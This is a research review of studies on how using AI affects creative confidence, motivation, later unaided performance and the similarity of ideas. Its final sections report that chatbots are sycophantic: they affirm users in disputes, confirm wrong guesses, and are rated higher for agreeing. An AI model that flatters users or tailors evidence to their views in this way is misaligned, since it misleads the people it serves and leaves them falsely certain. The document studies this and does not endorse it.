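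Some studies have also found positive effects, mostly in teaching. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows* summarises a study by Huang and colleagues in which architecture students taught with AI tools gained more self-efficacy than those taught traditionally. A study of primary-school art lessons, summarised in the same paper, had a similar result. The paper also cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues of experiments on ChatGPT in education, which found no significant overall effect on self-efficacy, though results varied by context and by how students used ChatGPT. The meta-analysis covers self-efficacy in general, so it is only indirect evidence about people's belief in their own creativity.

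### Pride in the work and connection to it

People can be pleased with something they made with AI and still feel that it doesn't reflect who they are. Across three studies in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in Britain and the United States to think of one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In all three, participants said they had felt less authentic, meaning less like their real selves, while making the AI-assisted work, by 1.19, 1.24 and 0.85 points on a seven-point scale.

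Two of the studies also measured how connected participants felt to the work, with items such as "This creation reflects who I am". Ratings were about 1.3 points lower for AI-assisted work than for work made alone. Participants also rated the AI-assisted work as roughly 0.9 points less creative. They reported more guilt and shame about it, but very little of either. In the British study, guilt averaged 1.84 out of 7 for AI-assisted work and 1.41 for work made alone.

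Nobody assigned participants to use AI, so these gaps may partly reflect what people choose to make with it. Someone might knit a present by hand and use AI for a party invitation, and would feel closer to the present even if using AI had no effect. In the British study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or do-it-yourself project as the work they had made alone, but only 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work. The gap in authenticity remained after Carson and colleagues adjusted for effort, so effort alone does not explain it. They could not adjust for how much each work had mattered to its maker from the start.

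People who gave AI a central role felt only slightly less authentic than people who gave it a minor one (correlation −0.13). Carson and colleagues take this to mean that even a little AI use makes people feel less authentic. But we would also expect a weak correlation if people mostly use AI for projects they care less about.

One proposed explanation for much of the gap is that people feel an AI-assisted work contains less of their love, which makes it feel less authentic. In the British study, differences in perceived love statistically accounted for 55% of the gap. When the researchers tried to raise or lower that feeling by having people dwell on the passionate or dull parts of a work, neither love nor authenticity changed significantly. It is therefore still unclear whether love causes the feeling of authenticity, since people may report both whenever they are fond of something.

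Angela Faiella, Aleksandra Zielińska and two colleagues asked 273 adults who had used AI to rate their creative confidence and creative identity, first in general and then when using AI (described in Dolan, 2025, *Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?*). Ratings for using AI were considerably lower. The gap was smaller among people who trusted AI, and people with more practice using it creatively also felt more creative with it.

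This gap does not show that AI had changed anyone's general view of themselves, because Faiella and Zielińska asked each person only once, in December 2023, when many people were still new to these tools.

Shen, Lee and He (2026), in *Generative AI in creative education*, measured students' confidence in their work separately from their confidence in themselves. Of the 133 students they studied on an undergraduate art course, 74 said they had used AI for their project. AI users were more confident in the quality of the finished piece (a standardised coefficient of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship) and more inclined to see it as something to exhibit (0.29). Their creative confidence was about the same as other students' (0.02, p = .872).

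Assessors, however, gave AI users 1.0 to 1.3 points less out of 20 for authorship, a mark for how much the work reflected the student's own intentions and decisions. Shen and colleagues adjusted for earlier grades and experience with AI, but students chose whether to use it, and those who cared most about a polished result may have been more likely to do so.

### Why the results conflict

The most obvious difference between the experiments is whether people saw work made by AI or used AI themselves. Confidence was higher after seeing AI's work in all the creative tasks, but it fell or stayed the same in the experiments where people used AI for a single session. This may be because someone who reads an AI's joke can feel superior to its author, while someone who has made a poster with AI can't easily dismiss the AI's contribution without dismissing part of the poster. People who use AI have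 also had fewer of the mastery experiences that build self-efficacy. No experiment here compared seeing and using AI with the same task and questions, so this explanation is untested.

The wording of the questions also matters. Reich and Teeny mostly asked participants whether they could do better than the work in front of them, while the design experiments asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I have a good imagination". A low opinion of the AI directly raises people's answers to the first, comparative kind of question. In the cartoon experiment, the AI label raised comparative confidence by 0.45 standard deviations but participants' ratings of their own captions by only 0.22. Reich and Teeny also found the effect in supplementary studies that used absolute measures, so the wording may explain some of the effect's size but cannot explain why confidence moved in the opposite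 direction among people who used AI.

In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows*, the effect on people's general belief in their creativity was −0.54 standard deviations, and the effect on their task-specific belief was −0.48. Only the first was statistically significant, because the second was estimated less precisely. The paper proposes that the two kinds of belief respond differently, but the similar effect sizes give little support for this.

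A more promising distinction is between how people judge the product and how they judge themselves. In the art course, AI users were prouder of the finished piece but no more confident in their creativity. In the experiment by Endres and colleagues, people rated their performance the same but their skills lower. In both cases, people judged the product more favourably than themselves. A study that measures only opinions of the finished work could therefore find a benefit, or no harm, even if people's belief in themselves does not change or falls.

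Expertise might also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The declines come mostly from students, and the catapult teams, which included experienced professionals, showed none, but their size, task and tools also differed. In the architecture experiment, AI's effect on creative self-efficacy did not differ detectably between students whose first sketches scored higher and those whose sketches scored lower. Carson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He in which experts lost more of their sense of ownership and control than novices did, perhaps because AI took over the skills central to their identity. If creative self-efficacy follows the same pattern, experiments with students would underestimate the effect on professionals.

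Small samples may explain much of the remaining disagreement. The architecture experiment had 18 people per group and the programming experiment had 29. In studies that small, only effects that look large reach statistical significance, so the published declines probably overstate the true one. The catapult result doesn't rule out a decline as large as either of them. This evidence makes it plausible that people's belief in their own creativity falls modestly after a frustrating first session with AI, but it doesn't show that people who use AI generally lose that belief.

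### Will the comparison effect survive?

The boost from seeing AI work depends on people thinking poorly of AI's creativity, and that opinion could change. In the experiments with the joke and the poem, participants saw identical work under both labels, so the effect depends on AI's reputation rather than the quality of its work. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025.

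In two further experiments with 800 people each, some participants read that the author had great emotional depth or was highly authentic, and others read that the author had little depth or authenticity. People were less confident in their own creativity after seeing work by the deeper or more authentic author, whether that author was an AI or a human. People can evidently revise their opinion of an AI, and their opinion of themselves changes with it. Overall, participants still felt more confident after seeing AI work than after seeing human work.

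When people rated AI and humans as equals, as they did for the factual paragraph, the effect disappeared. By the same explanation, if people came to rate AI above themselves, seeing its work would lower their confidence. Better AI work would lower it further, given how much the quality of a caption mattered. People might instead stop comparing themselves with AI, much as few people judge their arithmetic against a calculator.

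So far there is little sign of such a reversal. In the poem experiment, people who knew more about AI or had seen more of its work were no less confident than the rest, though people can be familiar with AI without admiring it. Nikolova and colleagues describe experiments by Millet and colleagues in which the bias against AI-labelled art was strongest among people who see creativity as uniquely human, and that belief may persist even if AI art improves. In mid-2026, participants in the British study by Carson and colleagues still rated their AI-assisted work as less creative than work they had made alone.

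It is also unknown whether either effect lasts in an individual, because none of these researchers returned to the same people days or weeks later to see whether their belief in their creativity had recovered. Reich and Teeny, Nikolova and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Tsakalerou and colleagues and the architecture researchers all measured people within the session. Krajcer and colleagues used reports from immediately after the experiment. The surveys by Carson and colleagues and by Faiella and Zielińska asked people to look back, and Shen and colleagues questioned students once, after their project.

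A related study of professional writing suggests that early reactions to AI can fade. Noy and Zhang studied 444 professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks. According to Nikolova and colleagues, access raised job satisfaction and self-efficacy at first, but the effect on job satisfaction had disappeared two weeks later. The closest thing to a longer record of creative self-belief is a 14-day diary study of design students, covered later.

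## What remains when people return to working without AI?

People who let an AI do a task for them tend to feel less capable when they do the next one alone. They also perform slightly worse on several kinds of task than people who never had AI. Those who work out their own ideas before turning to the AI seem to avoid most of these effects. Almost all of the evidence covers only minutes. Only two of the studies below followed people for longer than a single session, one with 61 students and the other with six school-sized classes at a university.

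### Copying from AI or drafting first

Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak ran the two-task writing experiment that Penn State reported, and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. The participants were 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management, who did writing tasks similar to those in their jobs. The researchers call copying and pasting the AI's output "passive use". Collaborating meant writing a draft and then refining it with AI, according to the abstract quoted in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*.

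After the first task, passive users' sense of ownership was nearly 20% lower than that of people who had written alone. Their self-efficacy, measured as confidence in doing the work without AI, and their sense that the work was meaningful were each nearly 10% lower. Collaborators scored about the same as people who had written alone.

After the second task, passive users still felt less capable and found the work less meaningful. The drop in ownership did not last, which makes sense because they had written the second text themselves.

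Right after copying from the AI, passive users felt less able to do the work, yet they rated their enjoyment and satisfaction up to 29% higher than people who had written alone did. Both ratings fell sharply once they had to write for themselves, and their satisfaction with the result was then 21% below that of people who had written both texts alone. Collaborators' ratings fell less. An employer who asked only about satisfaction right after the AI-assisted task would therefore miss the loss of confidence.

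Yin suggests that people who copy from an AI see it do their job well and feel that nobody needs them. But collaborators also saw the AI improve their work, so seeing what it can do is not enough to explain the drop. A simpler explanation is that writing a draft gives people a small success of their own, which Bandura calls a mastery experience, and pasting a text doesn't. Passive users had also written only one text by the end of the session, while the others had written two, and it is reasonable to feel less sure of a task after less practice.

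With about 90 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, so drafting first may have a harmful effect that was too small to detect. Penn State describes the loss of confidence as hard to undo, but the whole session took 20 to 30 minutes, and writing one text without AI gave people little time to recover.

Lee, Yin and colleagues also surveyed 270 people about their real work and found similar patterns in tasks other than writing. The survey can't show whether using AI made the tasks less meaningful, because people may hand over tasks that already mean little to them. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 408 people in which doing a task with AI also reduced their sense of ownership and meaning, though less among people satisfied with their jobs.

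### Motivation and boredom on the next task

Suqing Wu and colleagues studied how interesting people find a task after using AI on the previous one. Their four experiments, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, had more than 3,500 participants in total. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a subordinate's performance review (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some participants used ChatGPT on the first task and worked alone on the second, and others did both alone.

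The researchers summarise the results in an article reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. When people went from an AI-assisted task to an unaided one, their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the task for its own sake, fell by 11% on average. Their boredom rose by 20%. People who did both tasks alone changed little. AI improved the work on the first task, but the benefit did not carry over, and some participants' unaided work was slightly worse than that of people who had never used AI, according to Gülen (2025), in *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*

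These percentages appear to compare people's second task with their own first one, so those who used AI first may simply have started higher than those who worked alone throughout. Passive users in the experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues did start higher on enjoyment.

Wu and colleagues think AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones, and leaves people feeling less in control. But the loss of control can't explain why people were bored when they went on to work alone, because they felt more in control again as soon as they did. The boredom more plausibly came from the contrast with the easier task they had just done with AI. Gülen reports that motivation also fell among people in the last experiment who went from working alone to working with AI, so part of the effect may come from switching between the two ways of working, in either direction.

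Wu and colleagues suggest that employers schedule demanding solo work early in the day and AI-supported work later. That would avoid the switch from AI to solo work but replace it with the opposite switch, which also lowered motivation.

### Performing worse and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised trials that tested whether people also do worse and give up more easily after losing access to AI. The participants were 1,222 Americans recruited online. In two trials, they solved fraction problems, progressing from ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. In the third, they answered reading questions modelled on the SAT, the US university admission test.

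One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, the model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, the sidebar disappeared and everyone did three more problems alone. A session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay. The table shows results for the last three problems, with effects in standard deviations.

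| | People analysed | Solved: AI group / comparison | Effect | Skipped: AI group / comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The large effect in the first trial is unreliable. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained but only 74% of the comparison group, so, as the researchers point out, the comparison group had probably lost more of its weakest members. In the second trial, they based exclusions on three easy problems that everyone worked on without AI, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal. The gap in problems solved was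 six points, down from 17 in the first trial.

The evidence that people performed worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more often. All three trials found lower scores, but the difference in skipping was not significant in the second trial (p = .239), which was the largest and had the fairest fraction comparison. The reading result rests on roughly 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the other group. Answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips.

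Skipped problems counted as unsolved, but this explains only part of the AI group's lower scores. Among the problems that people in the second trial attempted, the AI group solved 79% and the comparison group 83%.

### Answers, hints and doing one's own thinking first

At the end of the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% that they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% that they had not used the AI. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the comparison group. Because participants chose how to use the AI, these results do not establish that hints are harmless.

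The people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although both groups had worked unaided. They had also improved by 11 points since the opening problems, while the comparison group had improved by one. Access to a chatbot they didn't use is unlikely to explain their better results with fractions. People who were keener to practise probably chose to ignore the AI, and those who were less keen probably chose to ask it for answers.

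*Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning 900 people, mostly young adults, to write an essay on a policy question in one of three ways. The first group could open the AI only after submitting a position and an outline, and then had to note where they disagreed with it and rewrite the text themselves. The second was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes. The third had no AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote an essay on a different question without AI, and raters who didn't know which group each writer had been in scored the reasoning from 1 to 7.

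People who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points (0.28 standard deviations) lower than people who had never had AI. Those who had outlined first scored 0.21 points higher than the no-AI group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple outcomes. The two groups that had used AI differed by 0.59 points.

The main analysis covered 659 of the 900 people. The exclusions included 69 people in the no-AI group whose writing looked AI-generated, which is hard to judge reliably. Putting them back left the effect at −0.38, and an analysis of all 900 people, with missing scores estimated, gave −0.39. The researchers had not preregistered the study, but the result held under every reasonable change they tried.

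This result supports the finding by Lee, Yin and colleagues that drafting first protects people's confidence, and extends it to performance. It does not show which part of the procedure protects people, because the outlining group also compared arguments, rewrote more and spent about a minute longer on the first essay. People remember material better when they produce it themselves (the generation effect), and that alone could explain the result.

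Guidance from an AI does not necessarily have the same benefit. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 640 people to find the word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". During three practice puzzles, some people saw the answer from GPT-4o, some saw its list of words associated with each clue, and the rest had no help. After playing Snake for a minute, everyone tried two puzzles alone. People who had seen the associated words were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than people who had no help (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). The accuracy of people who had seen the answers did not differ significantly from that of people who had no help.

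The guidance appeared five seconds after the puzzle, before most people could have made much progress, and it took longer to read than an answer. It may have interrupted their thinking without giving them much practice. In the essay experiment, people had to commit to a position before they saw anything from the AI. Whether the person or the AI goes first may therefore matter more than whether the AI gives hints or answers.

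*Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* (Chen, 2026) is the only study here of repeated AI use over weeks. It followed 168 Chinese students in six English writing classes for eight weeks and compared two ways of using AI. Students in two classes could use ChatGPT however they liked on three essays. Students in two others could ask it for feedback, questions and alternative outlines, but not for finished paragraphs or arguments, and had to explain what they did with each suggestion. The remaining two classes had no AI.

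In the final week, all students wrote an essay in a supervised room without AI. On five-point scales, students with restricted use scored 0.27 points higher for writing quality and 0.35 points higher for reasoning than students with free use. The p-values for these and two related outcomes ranged from .050 to .063. Chen assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so the comparison includes only four classes, and a livelier group or a better timetable could have produced the difference. Students with restricted use also had to do compulsory reflection, which might have raised their scores even without the restrictions. The results point in the same direction as the one-session experiments but add only weak support.

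### Changed expectations, annoyance or missed practice

Liu, Christian and colleagues propose two reasons why people give up more easily after using AI. The first is that people who see AI solve problems in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working through a problem by hand feels like more effort than it used to. The researchers compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to improvements and stop noticing them. Each use of AI would make unaided work feel harder and further use more tempting. The second is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, so they stop too soon. Both explanations are untested, because the trials did not measure how much effort people expected or what they believed about their ability.

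A simple contrast with the quicker AI-assisted work would produce much the same result, since any slow task can feel tedious after a quick one, whether or not AI was involved. But a contrast should wear off after a few unaided tasks, whereas the effects would grow if expectations shifted a little further with every use. Three test problems are too few to distinguish these explanations. In the experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues, ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction were high with AI and then fell below those of the comparison group, which fits a contrast. A contrast does not explain the result for self-efficacy, which was already low before anyone had to work alone.

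Annoyance at losing a useful tool could also explain the results. To control for this, Liu, Christian and colleagues gave the comparison group a sidebar in the second and third trials and took it away at the same point. But that sidebar contained only general tips or worked solutions that participants had already seen. Few people would have missed it as much as a chatbot that could give them the answers, so taking away a more useful tool, such as a calculator, would be a fairer test.

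The essay experiments provide better evidence on this point. People who drafted or outlined first also lost their AI, yet they did about as well afterwards as people who never had it, so losing the tool is not enough to cause the drop. People who had let the AI write everything lost more help, however, so annoyance could still have contributed to their drop.

Missed practice is the most convincing explanation for the fraction results. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by hand, and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to an earlier one. On this account, the comparison group learned more, and AI did not damage anyone's ability. Parents and teachers might care about that just as much, but it would not mean that ten minutes with a chatbot weakens people. Adding a group that spent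 the same ten minutes on something unrelated would show whether AI users lost ability or only missed a chance to improve.

Missed practice could also explain some of the skipping. Liu, Christian and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. However, people who have practised less are less likely to succeed if they try, so they have more reason to skip.

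Missed learning is a less convincing explanation for the results on essays and reading questions, since adults probably don't learn to reason much better from one essay. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had adopted the AI's text didn't rush the unaided essay. They spent 11.8 minutes on it, compared with 11.5 for people who had worked without AI. They may still have concentrated less, or the no-AI group may have benefited from having warmed up. The tests came too soon to show whether the difference would last until the next day.

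### Do people's ideas stay similar?

When many people use the same AI, their ideas tend to become more alike. If their ideas stay alike after they stop using it, their thinking has changed in some way, even if none of them notices. The best-known evidence comes from *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which studied 61 students in a laboratory for a week and tested them again on day 30.

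Each day, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object and then proposed new features for a product, except on day 30, when they did only the first task. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them used ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Nobody used AI on days 1, 7 and 30. The students produced 3,302 ideas and 427 product solutions.

The researchers measured similarity with SBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two sentences with embeddings A and B, the researchers calculated

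cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

where A · B means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the calculation is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is (12 − 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0, so they are unrelated. Averaging over many pairs of answers gives a figure for the whole group. These are the figures for the everyday-object task:

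| | Day 1 (no AI) | Day 6 (one group with ChatGPT) | Day 7 (no AI) | Day 30 (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Comparison group | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gap | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Most of the similarity disappeared when ChatGPT was taken away. On day 7 the gap was a fifth of its size the day before. Liu, Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the gap was still significant on day 30 (p ≤ .001), but it was also twice as large as on day 7. If the students had a habit that was fading, the gap should have been smaller after a month. The increase could be due to chance or to the new object, a sponge. Some students may also have used ChatGPT for the follow-up, which was a survey rather than a laboratory session, although the researchers state that nobody did.

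Results on a second measure were similarly uneven. The researchers plotted the ideas as points on a map and measured how widely each group's points spread. The two groups' ideas were spread equally widely on day 7, and the ChatGPT group's ideas were closer together only on day 30.

The number of ideas makes the study look larger than it is. Thirty-one people form 465 pairs, but one student with unusual ideas affects 30 of them. A test that treats every pair as independent evidence will find significant differences far too easily, and the researchers do not explain how their test allowed for this. A sound test would randomly reassign the 61 students to two groups thousands of times and count how often a gap of at least 0.06 arises by chance. Without such a test, the study gives researchers a reason to look for lasting similarity, but it is not good evidence of it.

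The same caution applies to the claim that the boost to creativity vanished. Judges rated the novelty of each idea, and the researchers added up each student's ratings. On day 6, the ChatGPT group scored 39.8 and the comparison group 14.8. On day 7, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0. Most of the boost had gone, but the remaining difference was about half a standard deviation (p = .053), and a study with groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.72 standard deviations or more. The ChatGPT group had also scored slightly higher on day 1, so some of the remaining difference may have nothing to do with AI. The researchers report no difference in novelty on day 30, but one of their tables lists a significant advantage for the ChatGPT group (p = .038).

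Kumar and colleagues tested similarity with far more people but over a far shorter time. In their other experiment, 460 people listed uses for three objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, some saw seven general strategies, such as combining the object with something else or adapting it, and some had no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help.

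People who had seen strategies then produced less original ideas than people who had no help (p = .009). Their ideas were also more alike, both within each person's set (p = .017) and across the group. People who had seen finished ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group in originality or variety.

Kumar and colleagues tested people about a minute after the AI's help ended, so their results can neither confirm nor contradict the day-30 finding in *When ChatGPT is gone*, in which students could get finished ideas from ChatGPT and their ideas stayed more similar. The results seem to conflict, but people also used the AI differently in the two studies. Kumar and colleagues' participants made little use of the ideas the AI showed them. Even while those ideas were on the screen, the group's own ideas were no more alike than other participants', so there was no similarity to carry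 over. The students in the longer study had used ChatGPT freely for five days, and their ideas had become much more alike. A strategy may also be easier to reuse than an idea, since "combine it with something" works for both a shoe and a bottle, while a clever use for a shoe rarely works for a bottle.

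## Do agreeable chatbots change how people see themselves and others?

People talk to chatbots about their quarrels, worries and opinions, and the chatbots often agree with them. After a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people are more certain that they are right, and in one set of experiments they also rated themselves more favourably. A three-week trial did not find that people saw themselves more favourably, but those who used an agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than those who used a neutral one.

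### How agreement can pass for evidence

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they walked out of a friend's party after an argument, and asks whether they overreacted. The chatbot has only their account of what happened. A sycophantic chatbot says they were right to leave, without mentioning how the friend may have seen the evening. The user may then treat the reply as a second opinion, although it mostly restates their own.

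There is some evidence for each of these steps. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average. Newer versions have since replaced many of these models, including GPT-4o. In the experiments that followed, the agreeable replies were less likely to discuss the other person's perspective, and participants often called the agreeable models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

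Sycophancy is also hard to spot. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with an agreeable chatbot and a comparison chatbot, and most could not tell the two styles apart. Many noticed that the replies differed but attributed this to their own prompting or knowledge of the subject. Such users may take a chatbot's approval as a sign of their own skill. People do recognise the behaviour when someone points it out. When asked about overly agreeable chatbots in daily life, 12 participants described chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing.

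### Why even a rational user can be misled

It might seem that only vain or careless people would fall for this. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a perfectly rational person can too. They start from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief:

belief after the evidence ∝ belief before × probability of the evidence if the belief is true

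In an invented example, a user is trying to work out which number sequences a hidden rule allows, and considers two rules equally likely. The narrow rule allows 10 sequences. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows 50, including those 10. The user guesses the narrow rule and asks a chatbot for an example sequence.

An agreeable chatbot picks one of the 10 sequences that fit the user's guess, the narrow rule. The user assumes that the chatbot picked at random from all the sequences the true rule allows. If so, this sequence had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 50 chance under the broad one. It is therefore five times as likely under the narrow rule, which raises the user's belief in that rule from 50% to 83%. A second example raises it to 96% and a third to 99%. The narrow rule is wrong, and the user became confident in it by reasoning correctly from a false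 assumption about how the chatbot chose its examples.

A chatbot that ignored the guess would choose from all 50 sequences. Each example would have an 80% chance of breaking the narrow rule and ruling it out. The chance of all three examples fitting the narrow rule would be 0.2³, or less than 1%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that the agreeable chatbot teaches people nothing on average. In the example, half of all users would guess the narrow rule, and one example would raise their belief in it to 5/6. The other half would guess the broad rule and receive one of the 50 sequences. One time in five it would also fit the narrow rule and raise their belief in that rule to 5/6, and otherwise their belief in it would drop to zero. The average belief in the narrow rule is then

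½ × 5/6 + ½ × (1/5 × 5/6 + 4/5 × 0) = ½

which is where everyone started. Individual users grow more certain, but of whatever they happened to guess first.

The proof assumes that users pick guesses in proportion to how likely they find them, and that they never suspect the chatbot of tailoring its examples. A user who knew about the tailoring would learn nothing from the examples and should not change their mind. The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a similar model in which each round of validation also prompts the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, so the error grows.

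### A guessing game with 557 people

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence in each of two further rounds, and they guessed and rated again. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, and one instructed to contradict it might offer 2-8-14.

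| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Confidence rose in the groups where the fewest people found the rule. Among people who never found it, those who used the confirming chatbot still became 10.5 points more confident. Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect, although nobody had told it to agree.

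The evidence that confirmation stopped people from finding the rule is weaker. The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots, which Batista and Griffiths had predicted, was not significant (p = .143). The fivefold difference between random numbers and ordinary GPT-5.1 was significant, but the comparison was exploratory. The researchers also describe the confirming chatbot and ordinary GPT-5.1 as statistically equivalent in how many people found the rule, but they allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, more than either group's success rate.

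Agreement raised people's confidence by 5 to 10 points, whereas sequences that contradicted their guesses lowered it by 21 to 57 points. An agreeable chatbot may therefore do most of its harm by not showing people the examples that would have made them doubt themselves.

A fifth chatbot was told to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, with no guidance on which sequences to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise had no obvious effect beyond that of ordinary GPT-5.1. The game is abstract and nothing depended on the result. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may likewise start with a belief, such as "I behaved reasonably", and be given reasons that support it, but they may hold that belief more firmly than a guess about numbers.

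### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels directly in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, in the role of the person readers had judged to be at fault. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a dispute of their own with an agreeable or a critical AI in an eight-turn chat. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares the agreeable groups with the critical ones.

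| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences were smaller when people discussed their own disputes, perhaps because they already had a view of what had happened. In the live chat, the differences were about 0.6 standard deviations for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair, calculated from the reported intervals. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeable reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

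A warm tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. Neither did labelling a reply as AI-written, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Wariness also gave people little protection from the biased writing assistants described earlier.

Participants also rated replies from the AI that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted that AI more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Developers who train models on user ratings therefore have little reason to make those models less agreeable.

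Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a critical one, so their results can't show how much each contributed to the difference. The agreeable AI may have made people surer of themselves, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that, unlike the quarrel experiments, included a neutral AI. Each of the 1,099 participants had a single conversation about a conflict. The agreeable AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. The questions differed from those in the quarrel experiments, but the result suggests that criticism produced a good part of the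 difference found there. But if people hear neutral replies as mild approval, a comparison with a neutral AI will miss some of the effect of agreement.

People who feel more in the right after a chat are not always mistaken. Readers had judged the imagined characters to be at fault, but nobody knows who was to blame in the participants' own disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in an earlier version of the paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have been too hard on themselves before the chat, or apologised needlessly after criticism. Participants also answered straight after the chat, so the experiments do not show whether anyone still felt vindicated the next day or actually failed to apologise.

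### Firmer opinions and a better opinion of oneself

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and five colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot told to affirm their views, one with a chatbot told to question them, and one with a chatbot given no special instructions. A comparison group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended this to abortion, immigration and healthcare.

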